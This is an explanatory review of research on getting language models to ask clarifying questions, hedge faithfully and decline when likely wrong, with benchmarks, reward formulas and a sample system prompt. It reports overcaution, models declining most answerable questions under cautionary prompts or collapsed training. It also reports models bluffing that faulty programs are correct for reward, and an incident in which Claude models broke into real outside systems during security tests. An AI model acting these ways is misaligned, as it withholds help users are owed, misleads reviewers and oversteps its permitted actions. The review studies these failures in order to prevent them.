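| Version of the model | Vague goal | Vague goal, details missing | Complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Prompt encouraging questions | 38.4% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
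| Trained to imitate good conversations | 82.0% | 85.6% | 6.4% |
| Trained to compare questions | 88.4% | 91.2% | 5.2% |

The prompt made the model ask more often but not more selectively, since it asked about complete requests more often than about those with a vague goal. Training did teach the model to distinguish between the two kinds of request.

The best version learned by comparing questions in possible conversations that Zhang and colleagues mapped out in advance. At each point, a stronger model with access to the missing details proposed several questions, and a simulated user answered them. Each question was rewarded for what it revealed immediately and for the average quality of the final answers it could lead to, minus a small penalty for long conversations. The model being trained then learned to favour questions that scored above the alternatives at the same point. When the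 researchers removed the reward for final answers, those answers covered less of what the user wanted, because the model chose questions that revealed something immediately but did not lead to good final answers.

The trained model's answers also met more of the user's requirements. On a scale from 0 to 1, their coverage rose from 0.49 to 0.64 for requests with a vague goal, from 0.38 to 0.67 for those that also lacked details, and from 0.58 to 0.74 for complete requests. The model rarely asked anything when a request was complete, so some of the improvement must come from making better use of details the user had already given. Coverage rose clearly more than it did for complete requests only when details were missing.

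The simulated user answers every relevant question patiently, so Zhang and colleagues regard their gains as an upper limit. The behaviour also transferred only partly. On the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, which Su and Cardie used, training raised the rate of asking from 1.1% to 16.3% for this model and from 1.1% to 34.4% for another.

#### Choosing the question that settles most

VagueBench needs records of what each user left out, but *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) creates training examples without them. Five different models answer the same request, and software calculates the semantic entropy of their answers. If it is at least 0.45, the request counts as needing clarification. One answer that differs in meaning from four matching ones is enough to pass this threshold, with either natural or base-2 logarithms.

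Answers can also differ because the models lack knowledge, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for one birthday. Asking the user would not help in such cases, so a further model judges whether the request itself is incomplete. If this judgement conflicts with the entropy, another model decides.

To choose a question, the system generates three candidates, simulates the user's reply to each and has the five models answer again. It picks the question that produces the most agreement among their answers. Yang and colleagues then train one small model on about 10,000 of these examples to decide by itself when to ask and what to ask.

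Without this selection, a model trained on the same decisions about when to ask was 12 to 21 percentage points less likely to ask about the right missing detail, depending on the benchmark. Deciding when to ask remains difficult. On the most general of the three benchmarks, the final model made the right decision 65% of the time, compared with 62% for the best untrained model.

#### Rewarding the model for naming what is missing

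*Abstain-R1* describes a small model that Liang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model shifts towards outputs that earn more reward. They did not reward abstention alone. Most of the reward for declining depended on whether the model correctly named the missing information, as judged by a second model. Leaving aside a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

| Question | Output | Reward |
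|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", and names what is missing | 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know", without correctly naming it | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

These numbers determine when the model earns more reward by declining than by answering. Suppose it would answer 70% of answerable questions correctly and can name the missing item in 80% of unanswerable ones. If u is the probability that the question is unanswerable, the average reward is 0.86u − (1 − u) for declining and 0.7(1 − u) for answering. Declining is better when u exceeds about 66%. If the model could never name the missing item, the threshold would be 85%. The reward therefore encourages the model to decline mainly when it can name what is missing.

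After training, the model declined and correctly named what was missing for 55.1% of the unanswerable questions in the researchers' test, up from 0.6%. DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, did so for 50.1%. The trained model wrongly declined 20.4% of the answerable questions, up slightly from 18.8% before training, but it also answered more of them correctly.

However, learning to decline also lowered the model's accuracy on answerable questions by about ten percentage points, which the comparison with the original model doesn't show. A version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, against 57.2% for the full version, and wrongly declined only 0.5%. Without the penalty for declining answerable questions, the full version would have wrongly declined 36.2% of them.

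The special reward also contributed less than its prominence suggests. Without it, the model still named the missing information in 50.2% of cases, mainly because it had first learned from worked examples. A larger model with five examples in its prompt reached 60.1%, got 70.8% of answerable questions right and wrongly declined 15%. A team that can afford a larger model should therefore try examples in the prompt before paying for training.

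### Missing information in medical conversations

Patients often don't know which details a diagnosis depends on, so they leave them out. HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, grades replies about health against criteria written by doctors and has a separate theme for seeking context.

In a 2026 *Nature Medicine* study by Bean and colleagues, models given full written cases reached 94.9% diagnostic accuracy, while members of the public who worked through the same cases with a model's help reached 34.5%. Zhang and colleagues loosely describe this as a drop in accuracy when symptoms are underspecified. The participants may have left out symptoms, but they may also have misunderstood or ignored good advice, so better questions could close only part of the gap.

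The value of asking depends on what the answer would change. If a user asks which painkiller to take for a headache, the assistant should ask about other medicines and about warning signs such as a sudden, severe onset, because the replies could change its advice. It doesn't need a full medical history. When delay is dangerous, as with crushing chest pain, the assistant should tell the user to call an ambulance before it asks anything.

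### Checking the assumption behind an action

An agent can act on a wrong assumption before the user sees it. Sikes and Sreedharan give the example of a user who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent. The user expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays at once from the current account, which leaves the user with overdraft fees. The chatbot did what the user asked, but it assumed a payment date and method that it could have confirmed in one message.

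OpenAI wants agents to prefer actions they can easily reverse. If a user asks for help cleaning up their email, the agent should archive old promotions instead of deleting them, and show the user a list of newsletters before cancelling any. It only needs to ask permission for steps that go beyond what the request clearly requires.

OpenAI warns that users who are asked to confirm too often may get into the habit of approving everything. For a long task, the agent can state its main assumptions once at the start, so the user only has to spot what is wrong. Before booking a business trip to London, for example, it can list the dates, the area for the hotel, a budget of $4,000 and the account it will use.

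An agent can also be wrong about whether its environment is real. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that the environment was a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

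Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, an agent should treat side effects as real even if it is probably in a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. That exception might have covered these tests, because the people in charge had told the models something false. An instruction can therefore support an assumption, but the agent still has to notice evidence against that assumption.

Before an irreversible action, an agent should identify the assumption that makes the action acceptable and look for evidence against it without changing anything. If it finds a conflict, it should stop and ask. For example, before deleting a settings folder to fix a crashing application, it should list the contents to check that they belong to that application, and make a copy. When an error could do great damage, even a small doubt justifies a question. If an error would waste 1,000 minutes of work, a check that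 raises the chance of being right from 98% to 99% is worth up to ten minutes.

### Questions that waste the user's time

Some questions are too trivial to ask. If the assistant is writing instructions and doesn't know whether the user prefers numbered steps, it should use them and let the user object. OpenAI likewise says that instead of asking a trivial question, it may be better for the assistant to state an assumption the user can correct.

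It is hard to train a model not to ask several questions at once, because a common way of scoring conversations rewards it. VagueBench measures how many missing details a model recovers per turn, and its simulated user answers every part of a question such as "Which city and what occasion?" A real user may answer only one part, or give up when asked five questions at once. An assistant should first ask the question that settles the most, and add another only if the user can easily answer both together.

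An assistant can also use a question to avoid work. It might ask "Would you like me to check the release notes?" when checking is harmless and the task plainly requires it, or "Which version are you using?" when the version number is in a screenshot the user has already sent. Training that rewards questions could encourage such questions, so a grader should check whether the assistant could have found the answer itself and whether different answers would lead to different advice.

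In the crash case, the assistant could ask, "Could you search the error log for 'settings.json' and paste the lines around it? If it isn't there, I'd look at the graphics driver next." The user then has one thing to find and knows why it matters. A poorer request would be "Please tell me your operating system, app version, graphics card, what you've tried and any error messages."

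## Getting the behaviour through prompts

Many developers build on a model they can't retrain. They can still write its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message) and software that checks replies before the user sees them. A prompt can be written in minutes and takes effect immediately. But small changes in its wording can have large, unwanted effects, so it needs as much testing as any other part of the product.

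### A short system prompt

This prompt applies the model rule to the troubleshooting assistant:

1. Before you answer, look for what you need in the conversation, the user's files and your tools.
2. If a claim affects what the user should do, name its source, as in "The log shows...". If you worked it out yourself, give your reason. If you are taking it for granted, write "I'm assuming".
3. If a doubt would change what the user should do, state it next to the claim it concerns. Write "almost certainly" for about 90%, "probably" for about 70%, and "my best guess, though it could easily be something else" for about 40%.
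4. If you have no grounds for an answer, write "I don't know" and say what would settle the question.
5. A wrong fix can destroy the user's data. Recommend a step that can't be undone only if the log or the documentation supports it. You may suggest an easily undone step as a guess.
6. Ask a question only if the answer would change your advice and you can't find it yourself. Ask one question per reply and explain why you need the answer.
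7. State plainly whatever the evidence clearly supports. Don't add general warnings that you might be wrong.

Lines 2, 3 and 6 each set a condition for one of the three behaviours, so that the model doesn't label, hedge or ask everywhere. Line 4 lets the model decline but requires it to say what is missing. Line 5 ties caution to things the model can check in its context, such as whether the log supports a step, because models follow confidence thresholds poorly. Line 7 is meant to limit the over-hedging that lines 3 and 4 can cause. The exact wording is untested, so a developer should try the prompt on a fixed set of questions and change one line at a time.

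### One question under three prompts

Suppose the user with the crashing application asks whether to delete the settings folder. The replies below are invented examples, not model output.

| Prompt | Illustrative reply |
|---|---|
| No instruction | "Yes. The update corrupted your settings, so delete the folder and restart the app." |
| "Say if you are unsure" | "I'm not completely sure, but the update may have corrupted your settings. You could try deleting the folder. I might be wrong, so consider contacting support." |
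| The seven lines | "Don't delete it yet. The update is probably the cause, given the timing, but nothing so far points to the settings folder. Could you paste the last twenty lines of the error log? They should show what failed. If you'd rather try something now, rename the folder, since you can change the name back." |

The second reply sounds more modest than the first but gives the same risky advice. It expresses the same doubt about everything, so the user can't tell that the settings folder is the weak point.

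### What permission to say "I don't know" does

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a blanket instruction to answer "I don't know" when uncertain. With this instruction, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of a set of short, often obscure factual questions, GPT-5 mini answered 29%, and the small open model Llama-3-8B answered 0.2%. A developer who copies such an instruction from another product can't assume it will have the same effect.

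The researchers' own prompt, I-CALM, has three parts. It asks for a confidence figure with each answer, and it lists five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. It also states that a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4. If p is the chance of being right, answering scores p − (1 − p) points on average, which exceeds 0.4 when p is above 70%. After each "I don't know", they made the model guess anyway, to see how many right answers it had withheld. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini.

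| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 97% | 53% | 99% |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 47% |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 81% |
| Software discards the answers with the lowest stated confidence | 56% | 32% | 82% |

The blanket instruction removed the most errors but also more than half of the right answers. I-CALM avoided losing that many right answers because it asked the model for a confidence figure. Without that request, the model answered only 25% of the questions. For this model, using software to discard the least confident answers worked slightly better than relying on the prompt, but I-CALM did better on the other two models.

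A general warning can do just as much harm. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They told it that some might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". All the questions had a correct option, but the model declined 57% of them. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 64% to 69%, while the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 64% to 30%. This is a reason to tie the stakes to particular actions, as line 5 does.

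### Stating a threshold or a penalty

A more precise instruction would be to answer only above a given confidence. Kalai and colleagues proposed putting such a rule in the prompt, with a threshold t. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so answering pays when the chance of being right exceeds t. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent version that subtracts t from answers and abstentions alike. At a threshold of 85%, a right answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and abstaining earns nothing. The average score for answering is

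p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t

The rule gives the model a reason to decline, but doesn't tell it what p is.

In practice, models follow such rules badly. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, that a right answer would earn 1 point and a wrong one would lose between 0.1 and 100 points. With a penalty of λ, answering is worthwhile only above a confidence of λ/(1 + λ), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100. The models declined to answer about as rarely at the highest penalties as at the lowest. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

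Zong and colleagues saw something similar with a version of their prompt that left out the principles. Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have moved the threshold from 70% to over 99%, but the share of wrong answers stayed at about 42%. Changing the reward for saying "I don't know" had a much stronger effect.

Kumaran and colleagues got a better response by telling four models, among them GPT-4o and DeepSeek, to rate their confidence silently, compare it with a threshold and then either answer or pass. The models passed more often at higher thresholds. However, GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it passed half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The same prompt barely worked on Google's Gemma 3, which passed on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt, 13 of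 which made Gemma pass on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%, and used the one with the highest rate. The questions were multiple-choice, and models passed by picking a numbered option to get advice from an expert model, which may have been easier to choose than saying "I don't know".

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on wording. Moon tested twelve versions of small open models on 500 factual questions. In this table, every prompt that gave a threshold set it at 75%.

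| Wording | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| The rule as Kalai and colleagues wrote it | 20% |
| The rule as points lost for errors | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| The rule with a request for a short reply | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| The rule with "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" | 91% |

With the last wording, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share of questions declined by less than one percentage point. A developer who saw the jump from 20% to 91% might conclude that the model was applying the threshold, when it was reacting to the reply format. Moon also told the models how likely their answers were to be right, but their decisions still hardly followed the threshold, so more accurate confidence estimates alone would not have solved the problem.

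Larger models respond more to the threshold, but not well enough. According to Moon, four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored higher by declining every question.

#### Moving the threshold into software

If a product should show only answers that meet a confidence threshold, the developer can have the model give a confidence score with each answer and use software to apply the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, Moon's models answered only 7% of questions when the prompt let them reply "I abstain", and 82% of those answers were right. When software applied the threshold to corrected confidence scores, the system answered 46% of questions and 71% of those answers were right. The second result is better if any answer with a more than 50% chance of being right is worth having.

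The software depends on accurate confidence scores. Moon corrected the scores using one set of trivia questions, then applied them to a set with more obscure subjects. At a 75% threshold, the system did worse than if it had declined every question. Wang and colleagues used their models' uncorrected confidence on very hard exam questions. Averaged over the high penalties, software raised GPT-5-mini's score from −0.54 to −0.09, where declining every question scores 0. All ten models improved, but none reached 0 because they were too confident about wrong answers.

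### Prompts for faithful wording

Prompts have been better at changing how a model words an answer than at changing whether it gives one. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) looked for system prompts that make a model's wording match its own uncertainty. Their measure is similar to the faithfulness score described earlier, where 1 is perfect and a model that always sounds certain gets about 0.5.

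Simply asking models to hedge when uncertain helped a little, and the exact phrasing of the request hardly mattered. The MetaFaith prompts also describe the model as having an accurate sense of its own certainty, and they list phrases with the probability that people attach to each, such as 92% for "almost certain" and 69% for "probably". Two language models wrote ten prompts each, which is why some cells below hold two averages. The questions were again about facts, many of them obscure.

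| Model | Simple request to hedge | With the list of phrases | With the list and the self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.73, 0.72 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.75, 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.63, 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.72, 0.74 |

The list alone produced between half and about three quarters of the gain, although Liu and colleagues stress the self-description. The list is also easier to justify and adapt, so line 3 of the system prompt includes a short one. Across ten sets of questions, the full prompts raised a model's average score by up to 0.24 compared with the simple request, mostly without lowering accuracy. Three graduate students compared three models' replies to 40 questions and preferred the MetaFaith versions 83% of the time.

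Newer models still fall short with prompts alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with MetaFaith prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61 on a revised version of the measure. Two small models that the same team trained for the task scored above 0.80. The prompts also made small models less accurate. Qwen3-8B's faithfulness rose from 0.54 to 0.63, but its accuracy fell from 55% to 51%.

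All these scores concern faithful uncertainty, so a high one doesn't mean that the confident answers are right.

### Required fields

A developer can also require the model to fill in a form before it writes to the user. For the crashing application, the form might read:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence, with source | User: crashes began after yesterday's update |
| Inference, with reason | The update is probably the cause, because of the timing |
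| Assumption | None |
| Missing information | Which component failed |
| Can the proposed step be undone? | No |
| Reply | Asks for the error log |

The model should list the evidence and any missing information before it replies, because it writes from beginning to end and can use them in the reply only if it has already written them. Software can then enforce some of the prompt's requirements by rejecting any quotation that doesn't appear in the named source, and by holding back advice to delete something while the "missing information" field has an entry.

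If a prompt gives the model a form to fill in, every field should accept "none". Otherwise the model is more likely to invent an assumption or ask for a log it doesn't need. Even with that option, the model may make up what it puts in the "evidence" field, and a real quotation may not support the conclusion.

### Draft, check and rewrite

Checking the entries takes more calls to a model. To produce a marked reply, a typical pipeline uses one call to draft the reply, one to split it into claims, one per claim to check it against the sources, and one to rewrite the draft.

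The delays below assume a reply with eight claims and three seconds per call. Actual delays vary with the model and the length of the text.

| Method | Calls | Calls in sequence | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 1 | 1 | 3 seconds |
| One prompt with required fields | 1 | 1 | Slightly over 3 seconds |
| Draft, then review and revise | 2 | 2 | 6 seconds |
| Draft, split, check eight claims at once, rewrite | 11 | 4 | 12 seconds |
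| The same, with five extra answers for comparison | 16 | 4 | 12 seconds |

The extra answers cost more money, but they add no delay if the software requests them while the model writes the draft. The user still waits longer than the table suggests, because a pipeline has to hide the draft until the rewrite begins, while an ordinary assistant can show its first words almost immediately. A developer can limit both the expense and the wait by running the full check only when a draft recommends something that can't be undone.

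Having a model review its own answer without new information rarely improves it enough to justify the delay. In the 2025 tests, Liu and colleagues had models review their answers and revise the wording. Compared with simply asking the model to hedge, this raised faithfulness from 0.57 to 0.64 for GPT-4o mini, but lowered it from 0.58 to 0.53 for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model and left it at 0.56 for Llama 3.1 70B. Meyer and colleagues likewise found no consistent benefit from asking for confidence in a separate call. The separate figures ranked DeepSeek Flash's answers slightly worse than figures given with the answer (an AUROC of 0.92 against 0.96), but ranked Claude Sonnet 5's slightly better (0.96 against 0.94). The check should therefore add information the draft lacked, such as a document, a tool result or a set of independent answers.

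The rewriting step itself seems reliable. In the 2026 study, Liu and colleagues gave a cheap second model each reply, a confidence score for every sentence and a choice of hedges to suit each score. The rewritten text was about as faithful as the numerical scores. For one model, the text scored 0.82 and the numbers 0.84; for another, both scored 0.83. The confidence scores came from models trained to produce them. A developer without such a model can use the same rewriting step with scores from repeated answers, but if those scores are wrong, the hedges will be wrong too.

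### When prompting has reached its limit

An instruction can bring out a doubt that the model already has some signal of, but it can't create doubt where there is no signal. If the model has learned a falsehood and repeats it in every sample, asking it to be careful gives it no more reason to hedge that claim than to hedge a true one.

A developer can detect this failure by comparing how often the assistant hedges right and wrong answers. Suppose a new prompt makes the assistant hedge 60% of its wrong answers, up from 10%, and 55% of its right answers, also up from 10%. The assistant sounds more careful, but its hedges barely help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. If further rewording only moves both figures up or down together, the assistant needs better evidence, a stronger model or training.

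Another symptom is that harmless edits change the assistant's decisions. If asking for shorter replies makes it stop declining to answer, or a paraphrase changes which questions it answers, the behaviour depends on phrasing and will probably break again at the next edit. The remedy is to move the decision into software where possible. The same remedy applies if the assistant behaves the same way whether the prompt calls a mistake trivial or disastrous.

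Labels can fail in a similar way. A developer can test for this by removing the error log from a conversation and checking whether the assistant still writes "The log shows...". If it does, the label is only a writing habit, and stricter labelling instructions are likely to produce more labels without making them more accurate. The software should then attach the source itself rather than rely on the assistant to name it.

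Long conversations are a separate risk. The experiments above mostly used single questions, so they can't show whether an instruction still works after thirty messages. Its effect could well weaken, because by then the model has many of its own replies to imitate, and a few unhedged guesses among them may lead it to make more. A developer should ask the same test question at the start of a conversation and again near the end. If the behaviour has faded, the developer can easily try repeating the key lines just before the user's latest message. If that doesn't work, the developer can start a new conversation from a short summary that still labels each inference, so that an early guess doesn't return as a fact.

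## Training a model to decline when it is likely to be wrong

A developer who can retrain a model can teach it to decline instead of relying on a prompt. Training can use examples for the model to imitate or rewards for its own answers. Either method can prevent many wrong answers, but it can also make the model decline questions it could have answered correctly, so the developer has to count the right answers lost as well as the wrong ones avoided.

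### Teaching with "I don't know" examples

In ordinary tuning, a developer trains the model on questions and their correct answers so that it gives similar answers. Some of those answers contain facts the model didn't learn in pretraining. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) argued in *R-Tuning* that such examples teach the model to guess. It can't produce the answer from what it learned in pretraining, so it learns to state something specific anyway, and none of the examples give "I don't know" as a reply.

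Before tuning the model, they asked it every training question, then added "I am sure" to the examples it had answered correctly and "I am unsure" to the rest. One variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty. Another needs no answer key to sort the questions: they asked each question ten times and marked the half with the most varied answers as unsure.

The developer has to repeat this sorting for each model. Suppose an example made for a small model answers "I don't know" when asked for the capital of Burkina Faso. A larger model that knows the capital would learn from this example to say it doesn't. Examples made for the larger model would teach the small one to imitate confident answers without the knowledge behind them. Tuning also changes which questions a model gets right, so even labels that matched the model at first go out of date.

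Early results were mixed. Models were scored out of 100 on how well their confidence ranked their right answers above their wrong ones. On factual questions from unfamiliar topics, a 13-billion-parameter model scored 77 with R-Tuning and 64 with ordinary tuning, while a 7-billion-parameter model scored 75 with R-Tuning and 78 with ordinary tuning.

A model trained to decline some questions can also start declining others it could have answered. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the variant that replaces answers, and counted a question as unknown if all 256 attempts failed. After tuning on factual questions, the model declined 91.3% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and got 2.4% right, down from 83.0% before tuning. Ordinary tuning on right answers also cut accuracy, to 16.3%, so part of the drop probably came from the model learning to give short factual answers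 to problems that required reasoning.

The share of "I don't know" examples also matters. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) taught two versions of Granite, a two-billion-parameter model, to decline questions before training them with rewards. The first learned to decline a random 30% of questions. The second learned to decline those it had got wrong, which left it declining about 60%. After the reward training, the first version got 35% of mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, while the second got 21% right and 34% wrong. Jha and colleagues blame the 60% share and suggest keeping it to 20–30%. Their test sets held only about 100 questions, so small differences in the results mean little.

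### The three-way reward

Reinforcement learning, the method behind Abstain-R1, rewards the model's own answers and so needs no fixed labels. The usual scheme gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, an answer earns on average

p − L(1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only when

p > L/(1 + L), or equivalently L < p/(1 − p)

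This is the same threshold as in the prompts that stated a penalty, but here the developer uses the points to train the model. For a 75% threshold, the developer sets L = 3, since 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0. The threshold is known as Chow's rule, after a 1970 paper on when a recognition system should reject an input.

Some developers reward abstention instead of raising the penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one w and an abstention a, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds (a − w)/(1 − w). Rewards of 1, −1 and 0.5 therefore give the same 75% threshold as 1, −3 and 0.

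Most of the studies below use a training method called GRPO. The model answers the same question several times, and software subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely. Suppose L is 3 and eight attempts give one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. The average is −1, so the right answer scores +2, each abstention +1 and each wrong answer −2. If seven attempts are right and one abstains, the average is 0.875 and the abstention scores −0.875. So the same reward encourages abstention on a hard question and discourages it on an easy one.

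### How the penalty decides where training ends

The threshold describes what an ideal decision-maker would do. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested what training produces. They gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, grade-school mathematics problems and let it reply "I don't know". Before training, it was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so the critical penalty was 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They then trained it for 100 steps at penalties above and below that value.

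| Penalty L | Threshold for answering | New problems declined after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (a quarter of the critical value) | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.88 (0.8 times) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 (1.25 times) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 (four times) | 90% | 99% or more in both runs |

The untrained model declined 2% of problems. Below the critical penalty, the model kept answering, even on most problems where its success rate was below the threshold. At four times the critical penalty, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. So in these runs, the penalty mostly led the model to treat all problems the same way, whether by answering or declining.

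The model's accuracy before training doesn't settle the outcome, which also depends on whether accuracy reaches the required level before the model stops answering. In the run at 1.25 times the critical value, accuracy on the problems the model answered rose past the required 75% within 40 steps, so answering began to earn more reward on average than declining. This model was also somewhat selective, declining 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and 1% of the others. At the highest penalty, accuracy reached 77% to 80%, short of the required 90%, and answering had stopped by step 80.

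#### The same race with unsupported claims

Bottman and Oblomkov also studied rewards for claims that nobody checks. In one task, a model has to say whether a program is correct. It receives a reward of b for saying "correct", without having to prove it, and r for reporting a bug with an input that makes the program fail. If it finds such an input with probability p, an honest report on a faulty program receives pr on average, so bluffing is rewarded more when pr is less than b. The safe option here is to say falsely that the program is correct, whereas in the mathematics task it is to claim falsely not to know the answer.

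Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. At a ratio of 0.95, two code models almost stopped reporting bugs, flagging 0% and 3% of faulty programs. Rewarding bug reports too heavily also did harm. At a ratio of 3, the models judged only 45% and 52% of correct programs to be correct, down from 80% and 74%.

To test whether improvement determines the outcome, one experiment trained models on logic puzzles with one of two rewards. The first rewarded an honest answer only if a program confirmed its proof. The second was given at random, with the same average at the start, so only models trained with the first could increase their reward by improving. Below the threshold, all nine runs with random rewards collapsed, while five of the nine matched runs with checked proofs survived.

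This suggests starting with a generous reward and making it stricter once the model improves. On the harder logic puzzles, models trained from the start at a ratio of 0.92 ended up honest on 20% to 47% of the puzzles where bluffing was possible. A model first trained under a more generous reward ended up honest on 78% to 82%. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small L and raise it as accuracy rises, though Bottman and Oblomkov did not try this.

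A probe fitted before training still separated the two kinds of logic puzzle in the collapsed models, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Training had changed the models' answers without erasing the distinction. All the models were small, with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and many conditions were run only once.

### Why one habit can take over

Suppose a model answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and gets 95% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones right. With L = 3, its average score per answer is 0.80 on the easy questions and −2.60 on the hard ones.

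| Policy | Average reward per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −0.90 |
| Decline everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy half | 0.40 |

It is best for the model to decide case by case whether to answer, but training starts from the top row. The same internal values influence the decision on every question, so the quickest improvement is to make the model less likely to answer in general. Hard questions reduce its tendency to answer more strongly than easy ones maintain it.

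*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a model gets stuck declining almost every question. If π is the probability that the model answers, the push from the reward is proportional to π(1 − π). That factor is 0.25 when π is 50%, but only about 0.0001 when π is 0.01%, because a model that almost never answers is rarely rewarded for answering. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but the paper proves that the penalty's pull back towards that model shrinks by the same factor. Meanwhile, the average reward climbs from −0.90 towards 0, so the developer's graph appears to show steady progress.

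The researchers reproduced the collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a mix of easy and hard factual questions. On 500 easy questions held back from training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten steps, in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so penalties on hard questions had made the model stop answering easy ones. A seven-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

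Standard GRPO can also override the developer's penalty for wrong answers, because it subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the spread of the rewards. In a group of eight with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's distance below the average and the spread are both proportional to the penalty L, so L cancels out. The wrong answer scores −2.65 whether L is 1 or 100, and a lone right answer among seven abstentions scores +2.65. Once answers are rare, training therefore favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, whatever threshold the developer intended. Bottman and Oblomkov left out this division, and a developer who wants a particular threshold should probably do the same.

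Che and colleagues propose leaving the choice to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and software then applies the threshold, as in Moon's experiments with prompts.

### What the remedies change and what they cost

#### Tuning the reward for abstention

The simplest remedy is to try several rewards for "I don't know". Jha and colleagues did this with multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, giving 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one.

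| Reward for "I don't know" | Threshold | Granite 2B: right, wrong, declined | Qwen 4B: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49%, 51%, 0% | 61%, 39%, 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46%, 46%, 7% | 60%, 33%, 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15%, 6%, 78% | 56%, 27%, 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0%, 0%, 100% | 48%, 10%, 41% |

Before training, and without the option to decline, Granite was right 47% of the time and Qwen 68%. Granite mostly stopped answering once the threshold exceeded its overall accuracy, and no threshold in the table exceeded Qwen's accuracy. This matches the critical penalty in the mathematics experiment, so a reward tuned for one model can make another decline most questions.

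Qwen's gain came with a large drop in right answers. When offered the option to decline, the untrained model answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% incorrectly. Training with a reward of 0.3 cut wrong answers to 10.3% but also cut right answers to 48.0%, so the model lost about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. With a reward of 0, right answers fell by nearly ten percentage points and wrong answers barely fell.

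Reward training alone did not teach Granite to abstain on mathematics problems without answer options. Before this training, the model said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases, so there were almost no abstentions to reward. A developer can first fine-tune the model on a few examples of abstention, but it may then abstain too often.

#### TruthRL

TruthRL uses the plain three-way reward with L = 1. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on factual questions accompanied by retrieved documents.

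| Version | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Abstention earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| Abstention earns 0 (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
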